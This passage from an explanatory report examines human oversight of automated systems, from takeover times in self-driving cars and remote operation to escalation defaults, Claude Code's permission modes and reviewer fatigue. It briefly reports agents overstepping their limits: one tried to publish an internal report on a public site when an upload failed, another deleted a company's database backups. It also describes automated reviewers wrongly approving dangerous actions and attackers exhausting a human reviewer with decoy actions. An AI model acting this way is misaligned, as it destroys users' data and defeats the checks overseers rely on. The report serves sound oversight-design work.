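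With 38 safe requests and two dangerous ones, *k* is 3.8. If the company adds eight planted dangerous requests and she can't tell them from real ones, *k* falls to 0.76 and she refuses on much weaker evidence. The table assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of request, with averages two standard deviations apart.

| | No planted cases | Eight planted cases a month |
|---|---|---|
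| Share of requests she should refuse | 5% | 21% |
| Dangerous requests she approves | 37% | 13% |
| Safe requests she refuses | 5% | 19% |
| Safe requests refused in a month | 2 | 7 |
| Extra work, at 10 minutes a case | 0 min | 80 min |

Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a dangerous approval is for the company than a needless refusal. If it is only five times as bad, the planted cases do more harm than good, even before counting the extra work. If it is 25 times as bad and the overseer has been underestimating that, the planted cases reduce the monthly harm from her mistakes by about a third.

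Bainbridge warned against keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's too. To keep planted cases from reducing the overseer's trust in the agent, the company should tell the overseer after each one that the agent didn't make the mistake.

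Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed cases could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. They also warn that recording overseers' performance is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may tailor their work to the measure. If bonuses depend on the scores, overseers have a reason to learn what planted cases look like, and their scores will then rise even if they miss as many real problems as before.

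## How much time a driver or remote operator needs to take over

Planted cases test whether an overseer decides well, but an employer also needs to know how long she takes. Researchers have often timed this in cars that drive themselves under limited conditions, where the driver may read or watch a video but has to take over when the car reaches a situation it can't handle.

Takeover time is the interval between the car's request and the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers use two end points for this interval. Some measure until the driver is physically ready, for example with hands back on the wheel. Others measure until the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down.

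Engineers also call the car's time budget its lead time, and any time left after the takeover is a buffer for steering or braking. Researchers separately measure how well the driver performs after taking over, for example by how hard the driver brakes or how close the car comes to a collision. Liang and colleagues list 38 such indicators and report no agreed standard, so two research teams could disagree about whether the same takeover went well.

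### Why the average driver is a poor guide

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. According to Liang and colleagues, its mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. Each mean covers a group of drivers, so individuals could have taken much longer, as Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*.

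Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton put 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles per hour and asked them to take over when nothing urgent was happening. Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A car at that speed travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton criticise designers for relying on the mean or median takeover time.

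Average takeover times can mislead. In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' review, older drivers who had been reading took over in 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If these times follow a lognormal distribution, which has such a tail, about one driver in twelve would need more than seven seconds, a time budget that researchers commonly test.

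But these drivers faced no immediate danger, and might have hurried if they had. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* associates shorter times with greater urgency, earlier practice in the same experiment and requests that drivers could hear or feel. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Another review, cited by Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) in *It's about time!*, estimated that drivers take 0.27 seconds longer to take over for each extra second they are given. A company therefore can't assume that response times measured under one deadline will be the same under another.

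Researchers recommend giving drivers much more time than the average takeover takes. In the experiments Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended times ranged from 5 to 15 seconds and left an average buffer of 6 seconds after an average takeover of 2.65 seconds. Liang and colleagues propose that a car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. They warn that a request made too early can seem like a false alarm, although it isn't clear how early is too early. One team considered 10 seconds acceptable after testing times of up to a minute, while older drivers in another experiment preferred having 45 seconds rather than 15.

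### A hand on the wheel

In Pipkorn and colleagues' experiment, drivers on a test track received a request either 9 or 18 seconds before they would reach an obstacle. The table shows the average time from the request to each step.

| Step | Request 9 seconds ahead | Request 18 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the dashboard display | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Hand on the wheel | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
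| First look at the road | 3.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Automation switched off | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Eyes on the road until the obstacle | 5.7 s | 9.3 s |

On average, drivers had a hand on the wheel before they first looked at the road. Reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex, and Liang and colleagues cite evidence that the time it takes hardly varies between situations. Understanding the road takes longer. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people watched traffic videos and then reproduced the cars' positions. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and at least 20 seconds to judge the cars' relative speeds.

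A driver doesn't need to know the position of every car to brake safely, so those figures probably overstate the minimum time needed. But they suggest that a driver can take control in three seconds and still know little about the surrounding traffic, so it is misleading to measure takeover time only up to the first touch of the wheel.

The type of problem matters too. In a driving-simulator study, *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) found that the hazard affected takeovers more than a secondary task did. Drivers made longer and more variable manoeuvres for a pedestrian than for a crash scene. Similarly, an employer who times overseers only on simple approvals will learn little about how long they need for puzzling ones.

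### When the warning comes before the danger

In simulators, people often drive worse just after taking over from automation than when they drive manually throughout. They steer late or swerve harder. But in most of these experiments, the request to take over arrives at the same moment as the hazard, so the driver has to put down the phone and take the wheel while already in danger.

Pipkorn and colleagues separated the takeover request from the hazard. Their 33 drivers spent half an hour in a car that seemed to drive itself, although a hidden human was steering from the back seat. At least six seconds after the request, the car they were following pulled aside to reveal a stationary balloon car three seconds ahead. All 33 steered around it, as did the 15 people in a comparison group who had been steering for themselves with cruise control.

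In an earlier study with almost the same obstacle, about a third of drivers crashed while supervising a nearly perfect assistance system that gave no warning. Some said they had expected the car to act. The comparison isn't exact, because those drivers were responsible for the driving throughout, but it suggests that an unmistakable request to take over can prevent confusion about who has to act.

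In a test-track study, *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) also found only small effects. Seventeen drivers steered through a set of traffic cones after either 4.5 or 14 minutes of automation. The request to take over came 5 to 7 seconds before the cones appeared, and nobody crashed. Drivers started steering slightly earlier than they had in manual driving, but they drove a little faster and accelerated harder. They had practised the course beforehand, and the experiment can't show whether the effects were small because of the early request or because the road was real.

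Average takeover time rose from 2.91 seconds after the shorter period to 3.53 seconds after the longer one. To switch off the automation, drivers had to hold down two buttons for 0.6 seconds. Most of the increase came from four of the 17 drivers who, after the longer period, let go too soon and had to try again. Without those four, the average after the longer period was 3.12 seconds.

Both experiments used Volvo Cars employees who were awake, in the driver's seat and aware that they could be asked to take over. The results are good evidence that an early warning helps such drivers prepare, but they don't show how a sleepy driver would cope after several hours.

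### What a remote operator lacks

A remote operator may be looking at something else when a car requests help. For *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) asked nine experts to set out the steps of remote operation. In remote assistance, the steps before taking over included receiving the notification, connecting to the car and assessing the situation. One expert said that remote operation pays only if operators use the time between requests for other work, such as monitoring the fleet.

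A driver who has been watching a video has still felt the car turn and caught glimpses of the road. Mutzenich and colleagues point out that a remote operator joins without that history. She can't feel the car move, the sound is poor or missing, and a camera image gives weaker cues to distance. Road noise can reveal a car's speed, which is partly why Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues removed it from their test videos for *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). An operator does have some advantages, such as extra camera angles and data from other vehicles in the fleet.

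How quickly a remote operator understands a problem depends heavily on the information the vehicle sends. Mutzenich and colleagues cite field trials in which people supervised robotic vehicles over rough ground. Operators took about 29 seconds to understand the situation when a vehicle reported that its planned route had failed, but 162 seconds on average when it requested help without giving a cause. Some of the unexplained problems may also have been harder, so a better message might not have saved the whole difference.

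A less crowded screen might also help. Wolf and Diermeyer had 36 people guide a car through a series of photographs by clicking on the road. The average time fell from 76.7 seconds to 64.8 with a display that showed fewer items while the car was driving itself. But participants used the fuller display first and then repeated the same scenario with the simpler one, so practice could explain the improvement.

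### Watching several vehicles and answering several calls

An operator who watches continuously may step in when she isn't needed. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), Bogg and Birrell asked 24 people to monitor videos from three, five, seven or nine automated vehicles at a time, spot any that were stuck and pass them to another operator. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (correlation 0.83). Over half of the unnecessary interventions occurred while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average.

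Normally a vehicle's border turned amber after it had been stationary for ten seconds, to show that it would probably move again soon. When Bogg and Birrell left this signal out, people intervened more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help. The researchers had expected them to miss more vehicles in trouble. The signal had apparently reassured people that the vehicle had detected that it had stopped. However, the signal was missing only from the last event in a vehicle's video, so something about the end of a session may have contributed to the extra interventions.

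Written messages had a stronger effect. Participants intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle sent a request for help, and held back 94% of the time when it didn't. Relying on these messages is useful if the vehicle can reliably detect when it needs help, but the participants would probably miss many failures that it didn't detect.

In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when several vehicles request help at once. They gave 23 people two minutes to guide between one and four cars through roadworks, using three methods of control: choosing from paths the car suggested, clicking a series of points for it to follow, or drawing its route with the mouse. As the number of requests rose from one to four, participants missed more of them and left cars waiting longer. Their average workload score rose from 5.5 to 9.5 on a 20-point scale.

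Cars waited least when participants chose from suggested paths, and participants rated this method the easiest to use. When four calls came in at once, participants missed far more requests if they had to draw the route than if they used the other methods. A company can therefore shorten the queue by making each request quicker to answer, provided that the car's suggestions include a safe path.

Colley and colleagues' participants were 24 years old on average and played video games for about 13 hours a week. More importantly, they were at the screen when the calls arrived, as were the people in Bogg and Birrell's experiment. Neither study compared them with people who had been busy elsewhere or had just woken up. The results help estimate how long an operator takes to assess and answer a call, but not how long she takes to get to the screen.

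### Network delay and human delay

Signals take time to travel between a car and a remote operator. Mutzenich and colleagues cite a telecommunications company's claim that a delay of more than 50 milliseconds makes the image too old for driving. Waymo's reported delays of 150 to 250 milliseconds each way are three to five times that limit. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers nearly 8 metres in 250 milliseconds. That matters a great deal if the operator is steering remotely, but much less if the operator only chooses a path and the car does the steering and braking.

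The same car would travel about 900 metres during the 29 seconds that an operator took to understand a named problem. No improvement to the network can remove that delay. Colley and colleagues cite safety advice that an operator shouldn't have to take over a fast-moving car within seconds. She can help more safely if the car is travelling under 10 miles per hour or has already pulled over.

### Adding up a time budget

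Suppose a driverless car stops at roadworks and calls an operator who is in the control room but busy with paperwork. The company wants to answer 95% of such calls in time. The figures below are invented, except for the average time the operator takes to understand the situation, which is close to the 29 seconds in the field trials. The last two columns show the times that 5% and 1% of calls exceed.

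| Part of the response | Median | 1 in 20 takes longer than | 1 in 100 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alert | 5 s | 26 s | 51 s |
| Connecting to the car | 4 s | 9 s | 13 s |
| Rebuilding the picture | 25 s | 57 s | 80 s |
| Deciding | 5 s | 13 s | 20 s |
| Acting | 5 s | 10 s | 13 s |
| Sum | 44 s | 115 s | 177 s |

The median times for the parts add up to 44 seconds, but an operator given 44 seconds would answer fewer than half of the calls in time. On most calls, at least one part takes longer than its median, and long delays add more time than quick responses save.

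Adding the 1-in-20 times gives a budget of 115 seconds, which is right if a call that is slow in one part is equally slow in all the others, perhaps because the operator is tired. If the delays are unrelated, few calls are slow in several parts, and lognormal curves that fit the table give about 90 seconds.

A company that doesn't know how the five delays are related can use 177 seconds, the sum of the times that each delay exceeds in 1% of calls. A call can take longer than 177 seconds only if at least one delay exceeds its time, which happens in at most 5% of calls. Once the company has timed enough complete calls, it can instead use the time within which 95% of them ended.

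A signal's round trip over the network would add about half a second, which hardly changes any of these totals. But if the car can't report what is wrong and the operator takes 5.6 times as long to understand the situation, as in the field trials, the 90-second total grows to nearly six minutes. About three-quarters of these stops would last longer than 120 seconds, the point at which California counts a stoppage event.

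All of these budgets apply only when an operator is free to answer. If calls have to queue, the company must add the waiting time and still leave the car enough time to carry out the operator's response safely.

### What carries over to software agents

The booking company can add up its developer's response time in the same way. Its agent could call her twenty minutes before the deletion step is due, so that she can read while it is still copying records. The agent's message should describe the problem, not just report that the task has failed. She should also practise resuming a paused job, because four of 17 drivers fumbled a button press they had learned the same day, and someone who answers one call a month may well forget a command.

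The takeover times in seconds don't apply to the developer, because drivers and control-room operators are awake and close to the controls, while the developer took 130 minutes just to notice the message. The company also needs a separate time budget for the night. If only 4% of the agent's calls come at night, a budget long enough for 95% of all calls could still be too short for every night call.

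The developer also has to work out what the agent has already done, whereas a driver can see most of what matters by looking at the road, however long the car has been driving itself. In one experiment that Pipkorn and colleagues describe in *Automation Aftereffects*, an extra fifty minutes of automation added only about half a second to takeover time, although people drove less well afterwards. The developer needed 25 minutes to trace five hours of the agent's work. If reading time grows in proportion, a ten-hour run would take her 50 minutes.

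Unlike a car at 70 miles per hour, a paused software agent can often wait safely for hours. A company can therefore give its overseers much longer to take over, but to learn how long they need to read the logs, it has to time people reading those of its own agents, including logs from the longest runs.

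## What the agent should do while nobody answers

The site is due to reopen at six, so the booking company's agent can't wait indefinitely for an answer about the forty extra records. The company has to choose in advance what the agent does if the developer doesn't reply. The table shows the company's situation at six under each choice, assuming the developer slept through the night and the forty records were real bookings.

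| Default action | Site at six | The forty bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | Closed | Safe in the old database |
| Undo the move and stop | Open on the old database | Safe |
| Carry on with other work | Closed | Safe if the other work doesn't touch them |
| Pass the call on | Depends on the answer | Depends on the answer |
| Go ahead and delete | Open on the new database | Lost |

### Stopping and waiting

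An agent can safely stop and wait if nothing gets worse before someone answers. The developer can then still delete the old database, repair the copy or abandon the move. Waiting causes a delay, which hardly matters for a report that nobody needs until Monday. But if nobody answers by six, the booking company gets no new bookings while the agent waits.

But a stopped job can get worse by itself. If the agent's database password expired at five and the developer answered at 5:55, the agent couldn't carry out her decision, even if it was the right one. It also matters where the agent stops. If it had been removing customer accounts from the old database as it copied them to the new one, and stopped halfway, the site couldn't reopen properly on either database.

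An agent that stops also needs someone to restart it. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, studied what happens after a driverless car stops because it can't continue. They cite an international standard that always requires human interaction for a restart, and they found that neither the standards nor the regulations explain in detail how to restart. One of the nearly thirty reasons they list for such a stop is a lost radio connection, which also prevents a remote operator from helping. An agent has the same problem if the network failure that halts its work also blocks its message to the developer.

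### What counts as a safe stop

When a driverless vehicle can't continue driving, it should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a definition from the British standards body BSI, describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. Its example reasons for stopping include a driver not responding to a request to take over. The word "minimal" can mislead, because the least risky state available may still be dangerous.

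*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of driverless vehicles that stopped in bad places. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in traffic lanes in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In 2026, one reportedly stopped in the way of an emergency medical vehicle near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin. These reports can't show how often stops cause harm, but they show that a car can avoid a collision and still endanger people.

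Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS (2022), argues that the usual definition of a minimal risk condition, from SAE J3016, is too weak. J3016 defines the levels of driving automation. At level 3, a human must take over when the system alerts them, while at level 4 the system must reach a minimal risk condition without help. But J3016 lets that condition vary with the system's failures. If a system can only stop in its current lane, stopping there counts as its minimal risk condition. Any system that reliably stops somewhere would then qualify as level 4, and there would no longer be a level 3.

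Smith uses "attainable condition" for the best state the driving system can reach with whatever still works, and "expected condition" for the state it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, regardless of the driving system's own limits. Under Smith's proposal, the expected condition must at least have the car stopped outside any active traffic lane, unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it.

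If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane meets the expectation, because even a fully working driving system could do no better. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors and the car stops in its lane because it can't detect a clear path to the shoulder, the driving system has failed, even though it did the best it could. Smith later applied the argument to the San Francisco blackout in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. A robotaxi that pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver wouldn't, is arguably only level 3.

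Smith concedes that it is hard to say where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. Moving to a safer place can also do harm. Tandon and colleagues include a case from San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and a robotaxi then struck her too. The robotaxi stopped, but then dragged her about six metres when it tried to pull over. A vehicle therefore has to check that it can reach the safer place without hurting anyone on the way.

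For software, the expected condition is the state in which a competent engineer would leave the job, given the databases and the deadline. At the booking company, the site would probably be open on the old database with every record intact. If the old server has burned out, the site can't reopen on it, so staying closed meets the expectation. But if the site stays closed only because the agent lacks permission to reconnect it, the people who designed the arrangement have failed. A company won't notice this failure if it defines a safe stop as whatever its agent does when stuck.

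### Undoing the work

The booking company's best default is probably to undo the move. The agent has only copied records so far, so it can reconnect the site to the old database and set the new one aside. The company loses a night's copying and has to try the move again.

Undoing the move also takes time, which leaves the overseer less time to answer. If reconnecting and testing the site takes 40 minutes, the agent must begin by 5:20, and the developer has 140 minutes to answer instead of 180. In the example, she would reach her laptop at 5:20, just as the agent began to undo the move. The company could let her postpone the undoing by replying that she is looking into the problem, but then a slow decision would delay the opening.

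Some actions can't be reversed. For example, as Tallam notes, nobody can unsend an email. Tallam's design pairs each action that changes an outside system with one that reverses it, and requires explicit authorisation for anything irreversible. Even a reversible step becomes harder to undo once other people or programs have built on it. If customers had already made bookings in the new database, going back to the old one would lose those bookings instead. An agent that confuses the two databases could also delete the wrong one while tidying up, so the company should write and test the undo procedure beforehand.

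### Carrying on with other work

While it waits, the agent can do work that will be useful whatever the answer, such as building search indexes for the new database or looking up when each of the forty records was created. Some of this work may be wasted, and all of it gives the overseer more to read. At the earlier rate of 25 minutes of reading for every five hours of work, a log that continued until 5:20 would take the developer about 12 minutes longer to read, and her answer would take effect at 6:07 instead of 5:55. A separate log for work done after the call would spare her most of the extra reading.

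Continuing with other work fails when that work turns out to depend on the answer. If the agent used the new database to send customers booking reminders, forty reminders would be missing. An agent may also look for a way around the step it can't take. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt.

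### Passing the call on

A second overseer helps most if that person is awake when the first is asleep. In the earlier test month, the booking company's overseers answered 30% of out-of-hours calls in time. If the agent could call two people who each answered at that rate, and their absences were unrelated, at least one would answer in time 51% of the time. The gain would be smaller if both slept through the same hours. If the second person were instead a colleague in another time zone who answered 97% of calls in time, as the overseers do in office hours, the figure would rise to 98%.

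The agent has to call the colleague early enough for her to finish before the undo starts at 5:20. If she were at a desk and needed 25 minutes to read the log, she would take about 36 minutes in all, so she would have to get the call by 4:44, or earlier if the company wants a margin for a slow answer. Calling both people at three would leave more time, but each might assume the other was dealing with it.

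An automated reviewer, usually a second AI model, can answer within seconds at any hour, but it may lack the most important fact. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code sends an action to such a model, the model sees the user's messages and most of the agent's commands but not their results. This keeps hostile text in a file from manipulating the reviewer, but it also means the reviewer would see the command to delete the old database without the query results that showed forty extra records.

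The reviewer would then have to rely largely on what the developer had authorised. If she had told the agent at ten to delete the old database after copying it, the reviewer might accept that as permission at three, even if she would have refused by then. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that an earlier version of its reviewer had let through. In most cases, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user's consent covered the action.

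### Going ahead

The agent can reasonably go ahead if the action is easy to reverse, or if the expected loss from a mistake is smaller than the loss from waiting. Suppose a late opening would cost the booking company €1,000 and losing the forty bookings would cost €20,000. Deleting the old database is cheaper than waiting only if the chance of a mistake is below 5%. If the company could instead undo the move for €400, the chance would have to be below 2%. An agent that has just found forty records it can't explain has no basis for putting the chance that low.

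The company can make it safer for the agent to go ahead by copying the old database to a place where the agent can't delete anything. In the PocketOS case, the agent deleted the backups too. With a protected copy, the company could restore the bookings after a mistake, though this would take time and there might be double bookings in the meantime.

A designer can also set this default by accident. In Tallam's scheme, an escalation suspends the agent until someone responds. But a pause can have a timeout, after which the agent resumes where it stopped. If a company set up the call to its developer as a pause with a three-hour timeout, its agent could delete the old database at six unless another check stopped it.

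### What Claude Code does

Claude Code's settings include several of these defaults. The table follows Anthropic's current guide to its permission modes.

| Mode | What happens if an action needs approval and nobody is there |
|---|---|
| Manual | The agent stops at the prompt |
| Auto, with a user attached | The software blocks risky actions and the agent tries another route; after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the software asks the user |
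| Auto, with no way to ask a user | The blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working |
| "dontAsk" | The software refuses the action without waiting |
| "bypassPermissions" | The action runs, with a few exceptions |

A default can change between versions. In Anthropic's earlier description of auto mode, a run with no user attached would end when it reached either limit. In the current guide, the agent continues. A company that relied on the run ending would now need another way to stop it.

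Auto mode blocks production migrations by default, so it would block the booking company's move. The developer would have to authorise the job specifically before going to bed, and she could also tell the agent not to delete anything until she has checked. The reviewer treats such an instruction as grounds to block the deletion, even if the agent judges that the condition has been met. But the reviewer finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, and Claude Code may drop the message when it condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

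In auto mode, Claude Code also refuses an action if the reviewer returns no verdict. This protects the old database, but a broken reviewer could block the commands the agent needs to undo the move.

### When users have been told they can leave

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explained at launch that users couldn't start a large task and walk away under manual approval. Auto mode lets them do so, and Anthropic now promotes it for tasks that run for hours. Yet when the automated check has blocked too many actions, the software prompts the user, who is unlikely to see the prompt if they have walked away.

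The escalation may also be hard to resolve. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 of its staff's actions, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If such mistakes were unrelated, three in a row would almost never occur. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest either that the check lacks information about the company's systems or that the agent keeps trying something risky. The user needs time to find out which.

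The limit of twenty mainly affects long runs, because the count lasts for the whole session. At the same error rate, an agent would reach twenty from mistaken blocks alone after about 5,000 actions. Long runs are therefore the most likely to stop and wait for a person, and they are also the runs that people are most likely to leave unattended.

In Anthropic's defence, the blocked action doesn't run, so a missed prompt usually only delays the work. That delay is acceptable for an overnight research job whose results can wait until morning. But a half-finished migration may be unsafe to leave stopped for long, so the user needs to know before leaving how long it can wait.

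### What the rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways and similar roads at up to 130 km/h. When the driver needs to take over, the car issues a transition demand, which it must make more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, which is called a minimum risk manoeuvre. Except after a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre. A car that held 130 km/h for ten seconds and then braked at the normal limit would need about 19 seconds and 520 metres to stop.

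The car must wait at least ten seconds before starting the manoeuvre, and the driver can still take over during it. The regulation falls short of Smith's floor. It requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances, but those include the car's own failures, and a car that can't change lanes by itself may stop in its current one. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a British proposal from May 2026 for further amendments, so these details may change.

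The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available before it needs help. The car looks for signs such as blinking and head movements. If it can't confirm at least two signs within 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and it must issue a transition demand if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds. The booking company could have its agent ask the developer to confirm that she is reachable before it starts any step it can't safely leave unfinished.

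Germany's Road Traffic Act requires driverless vehicles to have a technical supervisor, a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve its manoeuvres. The supervisor must contact the passengers "without delay" after the vehicle has put itself into a minimal risk condition, but the Act doesn't specify a number of seconds. Kröger and Brettin expect supervisors to make mistakes when a difficult case suddenly follows a long period with little to do, although they think supervisors may make fewer mistakes with experience.

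Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU safety law.

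None of these rules sets a fixed response time for the responsible person, as California's 30-second rule does for calls from first responders.

| Rule | Responsible person | Time limit for that person | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Driver | None | The car stops |
| German Road Traffic Act | Technical supervisor | "Without delay" for some duties | The car stays in its minimal risk condition |
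| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People assigned by the organisation using the system | None | Not specified |

A database move for a booking site is unlikely to count as high-risk under the AI Act, so the company would probably have to set its own rules. Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the stop function only to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", so the provider has to work out what that state is.

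## How to set the escalation rate and the overseer's hours together

The booking company has to decide how readily its agent should call a person and when somebody should be on duty to answer. People who have to review every action soon stop looking closely, so having the agent ask about everything may be less cautious than it looks, even though no dangerous action could then run without a person seeing it.

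### What too many calls cost

In Anthropic's August 2026 study, only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers blocked the dangerous command among their requests. Auto mode's reviewer, the AI model that checks Claude Code's actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only six that the reviewer had allowed. If both had checked every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, about half a percentage point more than the reviewer alone. The reviewer's catch rate also stayed flat through long sessions, while the testers grew less careful.

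Developers with their own work at stake might have done better than the testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. The software's result may overstate how well it catches subtler dangers, because the commands in the test were plainly dangerous. When Anthropic tried an earlier version of the software on 52 actions in which its agent had overstepped during its staff's real work, it missed 17%.

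Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

People were much more careful in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who ruled on every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time.

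They had an easier job than Anthropic's testers did. The requests were in plain language, the decisions for the whole day took them less than two and a half minutes, and more than a third of the actions called for refusal. Such actions are rare in real work, and people are more likely to miss things that seldom appear.

In a second group, an AI model screened the actions first and sent participants only ten, including all seven that went too far. These participants approved 46% of the seven, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Cutting the number of decisions nearly in half didn't make people more careful, at least over such a short day.

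A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw. All three groups said they felt highly in control.

Some users respond to constant prompts by switching them off, so an agent that escalates too often can end up not escalating at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

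### A simulation in which more oversight does harm

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how a tiring reviewer affects the best escalation rate. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them hard to judge, and had software score each for risk. The agent escalates every action that scores at or above a threshold and carries out the rest. The reviewer judges perfectly up to her capacity, a set number of reviews. Each further review lowers her reliability by two percentage points, until she catches only one dangerous action in five.

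| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the agent escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A lower threshold sends the reviewer more of the dangerous actions, but also more harmless ones, which tire her. In all three cases, safety peaks well below full escalation. The overall numbers are poor because the software couldn't score the hard actions reliably, and Turan claims only that the curve has this shape.

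An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 and the agent escalates 88% of routine actions, fifty harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If the agent escalates only 26%, the attacker needs about a hundred harmless actions before the reviewer starts making mistakes.

These results follow largely from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed and didn't fit to real people. The simulated reviewer never takes a break and, unlike real reviewers, makes no mistakes when fresh. The reviewer is also always available, even when the agent seldom escalates, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how much harm comes from escalating too rarely.

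### Earlier models of when to defer

Turan credits the main ideas to earlier work on "learning to defer", in which software learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Most such methods assume the person is equally accurate all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their method, FALCON, accounts for how many cases the person has already handled as well as how hard the next one looks.

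FALCON's simulated people improve over their first few cases and then tire. In one set of tests, they shared the work of identifying images with the software. Averaged over every way of dividing the images between the two, FALCON was 74% accurate, against 71% for the next best method. Another test used a curve taken from real radiologists, whose success in spotting abnormalities on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over a hundred readings.

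*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to addressing the overseer's absence. Its method, DeCCaF, divides fraud alerts between software and a team of analysts. It estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a given alert correctly, then finds the lowest-cost allocation that keeps everyone within their capacity. In tests with nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. The company enters each analyst's capacity when it uses the system, since people work different schedules and take days off.

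Alves and colleagues also warn against training the software to specialise in the cases it keeps. It would then be worst at the cases it normally passes on, and it would have to decide those too if the analysts were away. A company runs the same risk if its agent proceeds when nobody answers an escalation.

DeCCaF treats the analysts' hours as given. But if an overseer goes to bed because the agent seldom escalates, the overseer's hours depend on the escalation rate, so a company has to set the two together.

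### Combining absence and fatigue

Let *s* be the share of dangerous cases that the agent escalates, *a* the overseer's availability and *r* her readiness. If the agent proceeds when nobody answers, it avoids harm only when it escalates the case, she answers in time, and she decides correctly. The share of dangerous cases that end in harm is then

1 − *s*·*a*·*r*.

If the agent stops when nobody answers, an escalated case does harm only if she answers in time and wrongly approves it, which has probability *a*·(1 − *r*). Cases that the agent never escalates still do harm, so the share is

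1 − *s*·(1 − *a*·(1 − *r*)).

A company that uses this default must also count the cost of the stoppages. The inputs in the table below are invented, and they assume that an overseer who gets few calls is often away, while one who gets many is nearly always there but pays little attention.

| | Few calls | Middle rate | Many calls | Few calls, overseer on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases escalated, *s* | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
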